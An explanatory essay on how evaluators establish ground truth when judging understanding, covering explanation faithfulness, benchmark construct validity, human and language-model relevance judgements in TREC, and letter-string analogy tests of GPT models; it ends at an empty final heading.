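# Ground truth in evaluating understanding: how to decide whether a system's explanations match its competence

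## What counts as evidence of understanding

In most tests of understanding, whether of a school pupil or an artificial intelligence system, an evaluator sets a task (a probe) and scores the response. Because a correct answer can come from luck, memory or a trick, evaluators often ask for an explanation as well, which they must also score. The ground truth is the facts or labels that the evaluator takes as correct, and the reference answer is the particular answer, rule or label with which the evaluator compares a response. Evaluators can easily agree on a reference answer for the capital of France, but there may be no agreed one for a definition, an analogy or an account of how someone reached a decision.

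A pupil can give a right answer with a wrong explanation, or the reverse. Mara, for example, simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 but explains that she cancelled the two sixes. Tom correctly explains that you divide top and bottom by their largest common factor, 16, but makes a mistake in the division and writes 1/3. It is less surprising when both are right, as when a pupil divides by 16 and gets 1/4, or when both are wrong, as when Mara cancels the sixes in her next exercise, 36/64, and gets 3/4 instead of 9/16.

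A teacher who marks only the answers to 16/64 ranks Mara above Tom, which is probably the wrong order. Mara's rule of cancelling the 6s works for only three of the 81 fractions that have a two-digit top number ending in 6, a two-digit bottom number starting with 6, and no zeros: 16/64, 26/65 and 66/66. Tom's rule works for all 81 if he divides carefully.

### Correct, faithful, plausible

Ines also cancels the sixes in 16/64, but when she sees the teacher frown, she says that she divided the top and bottom by 16. That method is valid, but she didn't use it, and nobody who saw her explanation only on paper could tell it from an honest one.

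An evaluator can check whether an explanation is correct, faithful and plausible. It is correct if it is true of the subject matter, regardless of who gives it or how they reached their answer. It is faithful if it is true of the process that produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. Mara's explanation is faithful but incorrect, while Ines's is correct and plausible but unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of explanations for tasks that combine images and text, repeats a warning against confusing faithfulness with a sound argument for solving the task. Plausibility requires neither correctness nor faithfulness. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing regardless of whether the model was right or the interpretation was faithful.

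Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that faithfulness and plausibility should be kept separate. To show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful, they imagine a system that highlights words in a text to explain a model's output. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. People who use the system would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about which words the model relied on.

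They also argue that human judges should have no part in scoring faithfulness, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. This seems right about judges who only read the explanation, but less clearly right about someone who can run experiments on the model. Their objection to human-written reference answers is harder to rebut. A faithful explanation of a wrong answer ought to contain the wrong reasoning, and comparing it with good reasoning would lower its score.

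Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, points out that a model's reasoning offers no observable ground truth for checking its explanations, so researchers use indirect tests, which each have their own assumptions and can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study explanations that pick out the important parts of an input. One common test, sufficiency, keeps only the selected words and measures how far the model's score for its answer falls; a small fall is good. Another, comprehensiveness, deletes the selected words, so a large fall is good.

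Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations differently. In a made-up example, a model gives its verdict on a film review a score of 0.9. One explanation selects word A, and another selects word B. The score stays at 0.9 with A alone but drops to 0.6 with B alone, so A does better on sufficiency. Deleting A lowers the score only to 0.8, while deleting B lowers it to 0.5, so B does better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible for any two of three established tests. They conclude that the choice of test must be justified by the setting, for instance by the law that requires American lenders to state their principal reasons for refusing a loan.

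### Performance, competence and what a test measures

Tom's slip is a different problem, because most people would say that he knows how to simplify fractions and failed to show it. Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965) drew this distinction for language, between competence, which is the speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, which is the use of it in concrete situations. Natural speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, but we don't conclude from them that the speaker doesn't know English. On any test, performance is what a system does, and competence is the underlying ability that the test should reveal.

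Chomsky added that speakers who have mastered a grammar may be unable to become aware of its rules, and that their reports about their own competence may be wrong. A clumsy or mistaken self-explanation (a system's own account of how or why it reached an answer) is therefore rather weak evidence that the ability is missing.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, drew on psychologists' work with infants and animals to apply the distinction between performance and competence to machines. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests that they expect objects to fall and just have poor control of their hands. Working around a physical limitation doesn't always reveal a hidden competence. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky,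 sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the syntax, which strengthens the case that chimpanzees lack competence in language.

Firestone wants comparisons with machines to be "species-fair" in the same way. Image classifiers had confidently given the label "crossword puzzle" to patterns that people find meaningless, which looked like a deep difference between human and machine vision. But the classifiers had to choose from a fixed list of labels. Zhou and Firestone found that people given the same constraint chose the machines' labels more often than chance would predict. The human side of a comparison needs scrutiny too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

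The opposite error is also possible. Firestone notes that humans and machines may perform alike for different underlying reasons, in which case a high score overstates the machine's understanding. Mara's 1/4 is a small example.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to, and it determines whether a score supports a claim about competence. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers cannot observe personality traits directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, treats the capabilities of language models the same way. Researchers infer capabilities from scores, and the inference can fail if the model saw the questions in training or if some answers were labelled wrongly.

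In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They split each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. The task may not represent the phenomenon well, and the metric may not measure performance on the task well. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined their phenomenon, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity. Exact matching was used in 81% of the benchmarks and human ratings in 13%. Exact matching is easy to apply and objective, and it would give Mara full marks.

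One way to check construct validity is to see whether tests of the same thing agree with each other more than with tests of other things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 models on each of 56 benchmarks and correlated the rankings. Benchmarks of different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as benchmarks of the same capability. One test of social bias, BBQ-accuracy, correlated more strongly with the reasoning benchmarks than with the other bias benchmarks. The labels may still mean something, since larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, and Kearns finds that size can swamp the other factors behind scores. Even so, a good result on a "reasoning" benchmark is poor evidence for reasoning in particular.

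### A formal definition

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, try to cut through all this by defining understanding as satisfactory question answering. One never understands in general, they observe, only arithmetic or magnetism or Buddhism. So they begin with a set of questions, a probability distribution $\Delta$ over it, and a function $S$ that scores each answer between 0 and 1. An answer that scores 0 counts as ridiculous. "I don't know" is a permitted answer, and may score badly (for 1 + 1) or very well (for a famous open problem). An agent understands the domain if and only if

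$$\mathbb{E}_{q \sim \Delta}\,[S(q, \mathrm{ans}(q))] \ge PG \quad\text{and}\quad P_{q \sim \Delta}\,(S(q, \mathrm{ans}(q)) = 0) \le RID.$$

The agent's average score must reach a passing grade $PG$, say 0.7, and its probability of giving a ridiculous answer must stay below a tiny limit $RID$, say 0.001. The second condition rules out an agent that answers most questions very well but gives ridiculous answers to a few.

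Testing whether an agent's rate of ridiculous answers is low enough is also expensive. Suppose the limit is about 0.0005, which gives an agent a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions without a ridiculous answer. If an agent gives no ridiculous answers to 1,000 random questions, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below 0.003. Confirming that the rate is under the limit takes something like 10,000 answers with no ridiculous ones, which costs $100,000 if a person has to grade each answer at $10.

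Explanations let an evaluator ask fewer questions. If an agent explains an answer by giving a procedure, such as a piece of code or an equation, the evaluator learns how the agent would answer every other question to which the procedure applies. Mara's one sentence about the sixes settles 81 questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the example of a domain that is half multiplication and half literature. Once the agent has supplied its procedure for multiplication, the evaluator can spend every remaining question on literature, and each of these narrows the uncertainty about the average score as much as four questions from the whole domain would.

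They state openly that the saving rests on two assumptions, that the agent really used the procedure it gives and that it would apply the procedure reliably wherever it fits. Ines violates the first assumption, faithfulness, and Tom violates the second, which rules out slips of performance. (The mathematics also assumes that each procedure earns the same score on every question it covers, which isn't true of Mara's, though they say this can be relaxed.) The first assumption is in some tension with their view that only behaviour matters and that looking inside the agent adds nothing, because it is about how the agent got its answer. One could perhaps resolve this by reading the assumption as a prediction about the agent's further answers, but then somebody has to check those answers.

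An explanation that merely sounds convincing does not count as a procedure. A 2024 paper reports a test from November 2023 in which ChatGPT was told that event B took place during event A, and that event C began after A began and ended before B ended. Asked whether B or C started first, which the premises leave open, ChatGPT answered B and gave a numbered derivation. When asked whether it was sure, it apologised and derived C instead. The paper concludes that language models do not understand any nontrivial domain. That conclusion covers the models of the time, and the paper's definition of understanding does not depend on it.

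### Where the reference answer comes from

The function $S$ hides most of the difficulty, because somebody has to decide what a good answer is. Evaluators have used at least eight kinds of standard:

- An expert's label: a specialist decides, as a radiologist does for a scan.
- The majority of people: whatever most respondents answer counts as right.
- The designer's intention: the rule that a puzzle's author had in mind, as in a study of the rules that models state for grid puzzles.
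- Consistency with the system's other answers: whether a model that can define a concept also uses it that way, as in one study of defining and using.
- A mechanical check: a program verifies the answer, for instance a formal proof.
- A planted cause: the evaluator slips in a hint that changes the answer, then looks for the hint in the explanation.
- Later behaviour: the evaluator compares what the explanation implies about new or slightly altered inputs with what the system then does.
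- The internal mechanism: researchers measure or alter the computation inside the system and compare the explanation with it.

An expert or a proof checker can establish that an explanation is correct, but either would pass Ines. Detecting that her explanations don't match her competence requires a planted cause, her later behaviour or some view of the mechanism. Even this evidence is indirect. Sun reports the objection that tests with altered inputs may measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, since they don't establish that the same computation produced both the answer and the explanation.

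### When graders agree

Where people do the grading, researchers usually report inter-annotator agreement, how often independent graders give the same label. Raw agreement is misleading, because two graders who toss coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the formula as

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

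where $p_o$ is the observed proportion of agreement and $p_e$ the proportion one would expect by chance, given how often each grader uses each label.

Suppose two graders judge the same 100 explanations and agree on 85 of them, with one grader accepting 50 and the other 51. By chance, both would accept 0.50 × 0.51 of the explanations and both would reject 0.50 × 0.49, for a total agreement of 0.50. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, which means the graders disagree 70% less often than expected by chance (15 times instead of 50). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

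A popular convention labels a kappa of 0.70 "substantial", though *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, which uses the same bands to study surgeons' agreement, calls them arbitrary. Kappa also depends heavily on how often the graders accept an explanation. If one grader accepts 90 of the 100 explanations and the other accepts 91, and they still agree on 85, chance agreement rises to 0.828 and kappa falls to 0.13. Experts don't always reach high values. When Bean and colleagues had two reviewers code the same 46 benchmark papers, a statistic closely related to Cohen's kappa averaged 0.52.

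High agreement shows that the graders apply a similar standard, but that standard may be wrong. Two graders with the same textbook share its mistakes, and two graders who like confident prose will both reward it. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right that human judgement of an explanation measures plausibility, agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness either. Teachers could all accept what Ines said about dividing by 16, with a kappa of 1 across the whole class, even though she got her answer by cancelling the sixes.

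## Relevance judgements in search evaluation

In information retrieval, the study of search systems, graders judge whether a document is relevant to what somebody wants to know. Teachers can all agree about Ines and still be wrong, but researchers in this field have had the reverse problem since the 1950s. Their graders disagree constantly, yet the researchers have learned to get usable results.

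Saracevic (2008), in *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results*, describes the first attempt to compare two search systems. Two organisations with rival indexing methods indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for 98 requests and judged the results separately. Even after each side had reconsidered the other's choices, they agreed on only 30.9% of the relevance judgements, and they abandoned the test. Saracevic thinks later researchers concluded from this that they should never use more than one judge per question.

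### The Cranfield design and pooling

Search researchers still use a test design that comes from Cyril Cleverdon's experiments at the College of Aeronautics in Cranfield, England, in the 1950s and 1960s. It needs a fixed set of documents, a fixed set of questions, and a list of the documents that are relevant to each question. Any system can then search the documents and be scored on how well its results match the list. Precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of the relevant documents that the system returned. For his second round of tests, Cleverdon asked researchers who had written aeronautics papers for the questions behind their research and had them judge a set of references for relevance.

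Soboroff (2024) points out in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that the design makes several assumptions. One is that a document is relevant if it is about the right topic, whatever the other results contain, so a second copy of a news story counts as much as the first. Another is that one person's judgements represent those of all users. A third is that every document has been judged against every question.

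People can't judge every document in a large collection. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since the early 1990s, had 113 million passages in one of its 2024 tasks. TREC uses pooling to limit how many documents people must judge. Each team runs its system on a set of topics, which are written statements of what somebody wants to know, and submits a ranked list of results for each topic. NIST merges the top results from every list (the top 100, in the classic version) into a pool and removes duplicates. The person who wrote the topic then reads the pool and marks the relevant documents. For a typical task, this takes about six contractors two to four weeks.

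Documents outside the pool count as not relevant, although nobody has judged them. A new system therefore loses points for finding a relevant document that all the earlier systems missed. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, cites a 1998 check by Justin Zobel, who found that TREC's pools did miss relevant documents but that the missing ones were spread roughly evenly across systems. The omissions are therefore fairly harmless for comparing systems. She considers a biased set of judgements much worse than an incomplete one.

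### Assessors who disagree and rankings that don't

Ellen Voorhees of NIST studied whether one assessor's opinion was good enough in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (1998; journal version 2000). She used 48 topics from the fourth TREC. The person who wrote each topic had already judged its pool of documents. Two more assessors independently judged a sample of each pool, with up to 200 documents the topic's writer had marked relevant and 200 the writer had not. Picking one of the three assessors for each topic gives $3^{48}$ possible answer keys. Voorhees ranked 33 systems under many of these keys and compared the rankings.

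She measured agreement between assessors by overlap, the number of documents that both marked relevant divided by the number that either did:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

To compare two rankings of the systems, she used Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of systems and asks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. If there are $n$ systems and no ties, and the rankings agree on $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, then

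$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

Identical rankings give a tau of 1, and exactly opposite ones give −1.

Suppose system X returns documents A to E and system Y returns F to J. One assessor marks A, B, C, F and G as relevant, and another marks C, D and F. They share two of the six documents that either marked, so the overlap is 0.33. X has a precision of 3/5 according to the first assessor and 2/5 according to the second, while Y has 2/5 and 1/5. Both assessors put X ahead, so tau is 1. If the second assessor had marked C, F and G instead, the overlap would be higher, at 0.6, but that assessor would put Y ahead, and tau would be −1. The ranking depends on which system's score the disagreements lower, and in this second case both disagreements are over documents that X returned.

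In Voorhees's study, the overlap was 0.42 to 0.49 between pairs of assessors and 0.30 among all three. The mean tau between the rankings was 0.938, according to NIST's slide on the study, *Consistency*. The 33 systems form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.938 means that changing the assessors typically reversed the order of about 16 pairs. She got similar results when ranking 74 systems from the sixth TREC, for which a group at the University of Waterloo had judged more than 13,000 documents for 50 topics.

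Michael Lesk and Gerard Salton had found the same stability in 1968 with a much smaller collection. They suggested that assessors mostly disagree about borderline documents, and that averaging over many questions evens out the disagreements. Saracevic notes that in a 1992 study by Robert Burgin, four sets of judgements gave much the same results when averaged across 100 questions, but often different ones for individual questions. The scores also change with the assessor, and Voorhees warns that a system's absolute score means little.

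Soboroff, also at NIST, was surprised by Voorhees's result and tested how bad the labels could get before the rankings changed. In 2001 he and two colleagues picked documents at random from the pools and labeled them relevant. With these labels, the best systems looked like the worst. Javed Aslam and Robert Savell later explained that random labels reward systems for finding the same documents as other systems, so the best systems score badly because they find documents that the others miss. Rankings can therefore stay stable despite a lot of disagreement between people who are trying to judge relevance, but not despite every kind of error.

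Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's study on a 2019 TREC collection with 43 short web queries. Eight retrieval researchers, two per query, graded passages from 0 to 3. Cohen's kappa between them and the original assessors ranged from 0.11 to 0.19, and reached only about 0.3 when the grades were reduced to relevant or not relevant. Mean tau between system rankings was still 0.897. Ranks varied most for systems that used large language models or had learned from their outputs.

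Parry and colleagues also scored the new human judgements as if they had come from a search system. On a measure where a perfect match with the original assessors is 1, the new judgements scored about 0.81, and the best systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored much higher would probably have learned the original assessors' opinions rather than become better at search.

### Asking assessors for their reasons

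A label alone doesn't show whether an assessor misread the document, misread the question or clicked at random. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues therefore proposed that assessors give a reason with every rating. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues reported a longer study in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (2020), with more than 10,000 judgements of web pages by paid online workers. They found that asking for reasons made the judgements more reliable and easier to inspect, and that workers who were used to the task took almost no extra time. Reliability can improve even if the reasons don't reflect how the workers actually decided, because having to justify a rating may make people read more carefully.

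Reasons can also show that two assessors were answering different questions. Parry and colleagues had their annotators describe what they thought each searcher wanted. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined someone wanting to know how the condition would affect a brother or sister. The other rejected nearly every passage, having imagined a reader who already knew the medical terms and needed only the specific types. Their agreement was close to chance, though both applied their own reading sensibly. Parry and colleagues tried fixing the description for three queries and concluded that the query's ambiguity was still the greatest cause of disagreement.

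### Language models as assessors

If changing the human assessor hardly affects the ranking, perhaps a machine could judge relevance instead. Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) set out the case for and against this, and a compromise, in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*. They thought language models might not be ready for fully automatic judgements but could already help people to make them. Paul Thomas and colleagues later revealed that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had already been using language models alongside expert human labellers for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. They reported that the models were more accurate than any third-party labeller, and much faster and cheaper.

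UMBRELA is an open-source tool that reproduces Bing's method. Its prompt contains a query, a passage, and instructions to consider the intent behind the query, how well the passage matches, and how trustworthy the passage is. The model then grades the passage from 0 (unrelated to the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing at least part of an answer).

In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) tried UMBRELA, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in a live TREC evaluation with 77 sets of results from 19 teams. The model judged all 301 topics, and NIST's assessors judged 27 of them without its help. On those 27 topics, they compared the ranking of systems based on the assessors' judgements with the ranking based on the model's, both after averaging each system's scores over the topics and separately for each topic.

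| Measure | Tau, scores averaged over topics | Mean tau within single topics |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.944 | 0.767 |
| Recall@100 | 0.929 | 0.829 |

nDCG@20 adds up the grades of the first 20 results, giving more weight to those near the top, and divides by the total for the best possible order. Recall@100 is recall within the first 100 results. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the model's judgements could replace human ones for ranking search systems against each other. Letting people edit the model's labels, or having the model filter out irrelevant passages first, brought no obvious benefit.

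The model graded passages more leniently than the assessors did. Of the 332 passages in an average pool, the assessors marked 172 as not relevant and the model marked only 108. But the human label wasn't always better. For a topic on what change Marius made in the Roman Empire, one passage described him through clues without naming him. The model identified him and graded the passage "perfectly relevant", while the assessor marked it not relevant. Another assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European heritage for the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast". Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with the model, which had rejected that passage.

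The study's budget did not cover a second human assessor, so we can't tell whether two people would have done better than 0.553 within single topics. This seems to me the study's biggest gap, because Voorhees's work suggests that people would disagree too.

Later work also finds generous models and fairly stable rankings, with some exceptions. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study on a specialised collection in Brazilian Portuguese, found that model judgements were good enough to compare systems by nDCG@10 or by the rank of the first relevant result, but not by precision or recall in the first ten results. Asking the model for a rationale made the rankings more accurate but did not make the model less generous. The study still calls judgements by several human experts the gold standard, though it suggests a model may be a reasonable substitute where the budget allows only one human annotator.

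### The circularity argument

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*, replied that the conclusion of Upadhyay and colleagues did not hold up. They said their 2023 paper with Faggioli had reached the opposite conclusion from similar evidence. They worried about manipulation and circularity. The worry about manipulation has some basis, since Marwah Alaofi and colleagues found that passages that models wrongly judge relevant often contain words from the query, which anyone can add to a web page.

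Soboroff gives the fullest version of the circularity argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. Searching and judging are the same task, because both predict whether a document is relevant to a request.
2. A score measures how closely a system matches the answer key. A system that matches it exactly gets full marks, and no system can get more.
3. If a model writes the key, a system that is better than the model has to disagree with it somewhere. It loses points for each disagreement, even when it is right.
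4. A system built on the same model will tend to make the same mistakes, and the key counts those as correct.

Suppose five documents are truly relevant, and the judge model finds four of them but wrongly accepts a sixth document. A system built on that model returns the judge's five documents and is given a precision of 1, although its true precision is 0.8. A better system that returns all five relevant documents is given only 0.8, when its true precision is 1. The evaluation therefore ranks the worse system higher, and it would also underrate a new model that improved on the judge.

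One reply is that the same ceiling exists when a person writes the answer key. Soboroff accepts this, and says that "super-human" results on such benchmarks are just measurement error. Steps 1 to 3 apply equally to a human assessor, so the case against models in particular rests on step 4. A person is less likely than a model to make the same mistakes as the systems under test. But this independence can weaken as developers keep tuning systems on the same human labels, and Parry and colleagues suspect this has happened with their 2019 collection.

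Another reply is that the judge may have knowledge that the systems it scores lack. Soboroff allows for this when, for example, the judge has learned from human judgements on the topics in the test. He also thinks models could look for assessors' mistakes or produce rough training data. He is less convinced that a model could be a good judge just because it is large, since one could then use it as the search system. That may currently be too slow and expensive, which gives the judge some advantage, but he expects the cost to fall. The two roles already overlap in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), which judges relevance with models normally used to reorder search results.

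The high taus that defenders can also cite are weaker evidence than they look, because favouritism towards one system barely lowers tau. With 77 sets of results there are 2,926 pairs. If the judge's favouritism lifted one system from 20th place to first and left the rest in order, only 19 pairs would change, and tau would still be 0.987. A tau of 0.89 leaves room for about 160 reversed pairs, and it matters a great deal whether these are scattered at random or all involve systems that resemble the judge. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) cites a study in which model judges tended to prefer results from other language models. A more direct test would check whether systems built on the judge's own model rank higher under its labels than under human ones.

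### What a stable ranking supports

When labels from several independent assessors produce the same ranking, it is reasonable to believe that the system that does better on average will do so whichever of those assessors judges the documents. Most search researchers need only this, and Voorhees never claimed more. A stable ranking does not mean that the individual labels are right. In the example with X and Y, the assessors contradicted each other on four of the six documents, and their labels still produced the same ranking.

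This matters when evaluating whether the judge itself understands relevance. A tau of 0.89 shows that a model's labels are useful in aggregate, but a judge could reach it while making many mistakes if they happened to be spread evenly across the systems. Evaluators would have to compare the labels document by document, find out how often two people disagree on the same documents, and ask what each judge took the question to mean. Even then, the dysarthria query would have two defensible answers.

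## Letter-string analogies

The dysarthria query had two defensible answers by accident. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote puzzles that have several on purpose. If the string abc changes to abd, what is the same change to ijk? And what is it to xyz? Hofstadter (1984), in *The Copycat Project*, proposed puzzles like these as a small, clean setting for studying how people make analogies. Mitchell (2001), in *Analogy-Making as a Complex Adaptive System*, lists rival answers with the rule behind each:

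| Puzzle | Answer | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| ijk | ijl | Replace the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet |
| ijk | ijd | Replace the last letter with d |
| ijk | ijk | Replace every c with d (there are none) |
| ijk | abd | Replace any string with abd |
| xyz | xya | Replace the last letter with the next one, letting the alphabet start again after z |
| xyz | xyd | Replace the last letter with d |
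| xyz | xyy | Since z has no next letter, use the one before it |
| xyz | wyz | Replace the first letter with the letter before it |

Almost everyone prefers ijl straight away. With xyz, most people answer xya, but Mitchell thinks wyz is the insightful answer. The string abc sits at the start of the alphabet and xyz at the end, so they are mirror images, with a corresponding to z and c to x. If c moves one step forward, away from the start, then x should move one step back, away from the end, and become w. Mitchell reports that many people find this answer insightful even if they didn't think of it themselves. The answer people give most often can therefore differ from the one they admire most, and an evaluator who wants a single reference answer has to choose between them.

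### Quality as a matter of degree

For the string PQRS, Hofstadter listed eleven rules "roughly in descending order of quality", from changing the last letter to its successor (PQRT) down to replacing the whole string (ABD). He said he made no claim to objectivity, and he didn't try to settle which answers were correct. Three of the eleven rules leave PQRS unchanged, so someone who answers PQRS could be following any of the three, and only another puzzle would show which.

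He ranked answers instead of marking them right or wrong because no fixed rule gives the best answer for every string. Replacing c with d seems silly for ijk, which has no c. It is more tempting for cde, where the choice between cdf and dde is closer. Mitchell similarly finds xyd more reasonable for xyz than ijd is for ijk, because the obvious rule of replacing the last letter with its successor fails when that letter is z.

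This leaves human taste as the standard. Hofstadter had tried the puzzles on many people and thought that nobody can stop judging which features of a situation matter. Mitchell jokes that anyone who preferred ijd would have been eaten by tigers in the Pleistocene. Her argument is that people share these preferences because similar judgements once helped them to survive. She doesn't test this, and it would support ijl much better than wyz, because most people don't think of wyz.

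Hofstadter and Mitchell built a computer program, Copycat, that solves the puzzles and rates its own solutions. Many small pieces of code, chosen partly at random, look for structure in the strings, such as b following a or jjj forming a group. A number called the temperature starts at 100 and falls as the program builds structures that fit together. The program chooses more randomly at higher temperatures. The temperature at the end of a run is the program's rating of its answer, with lower temperatures indicating better answers.

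In one of their test puzzles, abc becomes abd, and the solver must say what mrrjjj becomes. Most people answer mrrkkk. But the groups in mrrjjj have lengths 1, 2 and 3, a sequence like abc, so another answer is to lengthen the last group, giving mrrjjjj. In 1,000 runs, Copycat answered mrrkkk 705 times, with an average final temperature of 43, and mrrjjjj 42 times, with an average of 21. Mitchell and Hofstadter (1990) concluded in *The Right Concept at the Right Time*, from an earlier set of runs, that "obviousness and elegance are independent".

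Copycat's ratings match its designers' taste, but this is weak evidence that the taste is right, because Hofstadter believed that deeper analogies are more abstract and planned to bias the program towards abstract descriptions. Copycat also couldn't give reasons for its ratings, so Marshall (1999) extended it in *Metacat* to keep a record of its own processing and use it to compare two answers and explain the difference. A strength of Copycat's scoring is that it separates how often an answer occurs from how good it is.

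### How the puzzles became a benchmark

In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave letter-string puzzles and other analogy tests to 57 undergraduates and to GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The letter-string puzzles used six kinds of change: extending a sequence, replacing the last letter with its successor, replacing the first with its predecessor, removing a repeated letter, fixing a letter that is out of place, and sorting. Harder versions added up to three complications, such as a reversed string or doubled letters. GPT-3 outscored the average student on most types of puzzle, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without training for the task.

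According to Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb's team based its answer key on its own intuitions about which answer to each puzzle showed abstract reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell (the same Mitchell who worked on Copycat) kept this key for their own experiments, although they wrote that such puzzles have no single correct answer. Hodel and West (2024), in *Response*, also kept it, while acknowledging Mitchell's point that "accuracy" wrongly implies one right answer. All three teams needed the same key to compare their results, so the dispute that followed was mostly about what the scores meant.

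The answer key consists of the answers the puzzle designers intended, and the usual defence of it is that people generally agree with those answers. That is probably true for the simplest puzzles. When Lewis and Mitchell tested 263 people online, about three quarters of the answers to such puzzles matched the key. Only 26% matched when the puzzles had three complications. The intended answer may still be the most common one at that level, but we can't tell from the score alone.

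### Altered alphabets

Hodel and West objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles in its training data, since many web pages discuss them. They wrote task variants, which need the same reasoning as the original puzzles but look unfamiliar. Each came with a shuffled alphabet, and some steps skipped a letter. They gave the variants to GPT-3 and 121 undergraduates. The students did about as well as on the original puzzles, though Webb had predicted that people would struggle too. GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six kinds of change. It did much better on removing a repeated letter and sorting, which don't require supplying a new letter.

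They didn't think the comparison settled whether GPT-3 could reason by analogy. They pointed out that adults would probably outscore children on these puzzles, and nobody would conclude from that that children can't make analogies. In their view, the human results showed only that the changed puzzles were fair.

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, had called such variants "counterfactual tasks" and valued them only as a measure of how far a model's abilities generalise. Lewis and Mitchell made the variation more systematic. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced it with a sequence of symbols, and tested three OpenAI models alongside people. These are the percentages of answers that matched the key, averaged over the ordinary and altered alphabets:

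| Solver | No complications | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 75.4 | 35.8 | 31.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-3 | 48.8 | 33.3 | 19.4 | 16.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0 | 17.5 | 13.1 | 7.8 |
| GPT-4 | 45.2 | 27.1 | 21.9 | 19.5 |

On the simplest puzzles, human scores stayed roughly level as the alphabet became stranger, while the models' scores dropped. That pattern matters more than the gap between 75.4% and 45.2%, because a solver who understands "the next letter" should be able to apply it to any alphabet. On the hardest puzzles, everyone did badly with every alphabet, so those results provide little evidence about robustness.

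Lewis and Mitchell also varied two other tests from the 2023 paper. In one, the solver fills a gap in a grid of digits. Moving the gap away from the bottom right corner cut GPT-4's score from 81% to 48%, while the human score went from 72% to 77%. Swapping the digits for symbols made little difference to either score.

The other test asks which of two stories is the better analogy to a third. In one item, a mule wants to find out whether some pears are rotten but can't reach them. In the matching story, a girl wants to find out whether some records are bad but can't afford them. In the wrong story, the same girl can't afford the records and consoles herself by deciding that they are probably boring. Webb's team had tested GPT-4 on 18 such items, presenting the two answer choices in both orders. Lewis and Mitchell noticed in those data that GPT-4 chose correctly on 16 of the 18 items when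 the better story came first and on 11 when it came second. When they ran the test themselves, it chose correctly on 18 and 13. People were right 78% of the time in either order.

This test is small but has an advantage over the letter strings. The order of two stories can't change which is the better analogy, so a solver that changes its choice when the order changes must be wrong at least once, regardless of the answer key. In the original data, GPT-4's choice depended on the order for at least five of the 18 items, which a disagreement about the best answer can't explain.

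### Was counting the obstacle?

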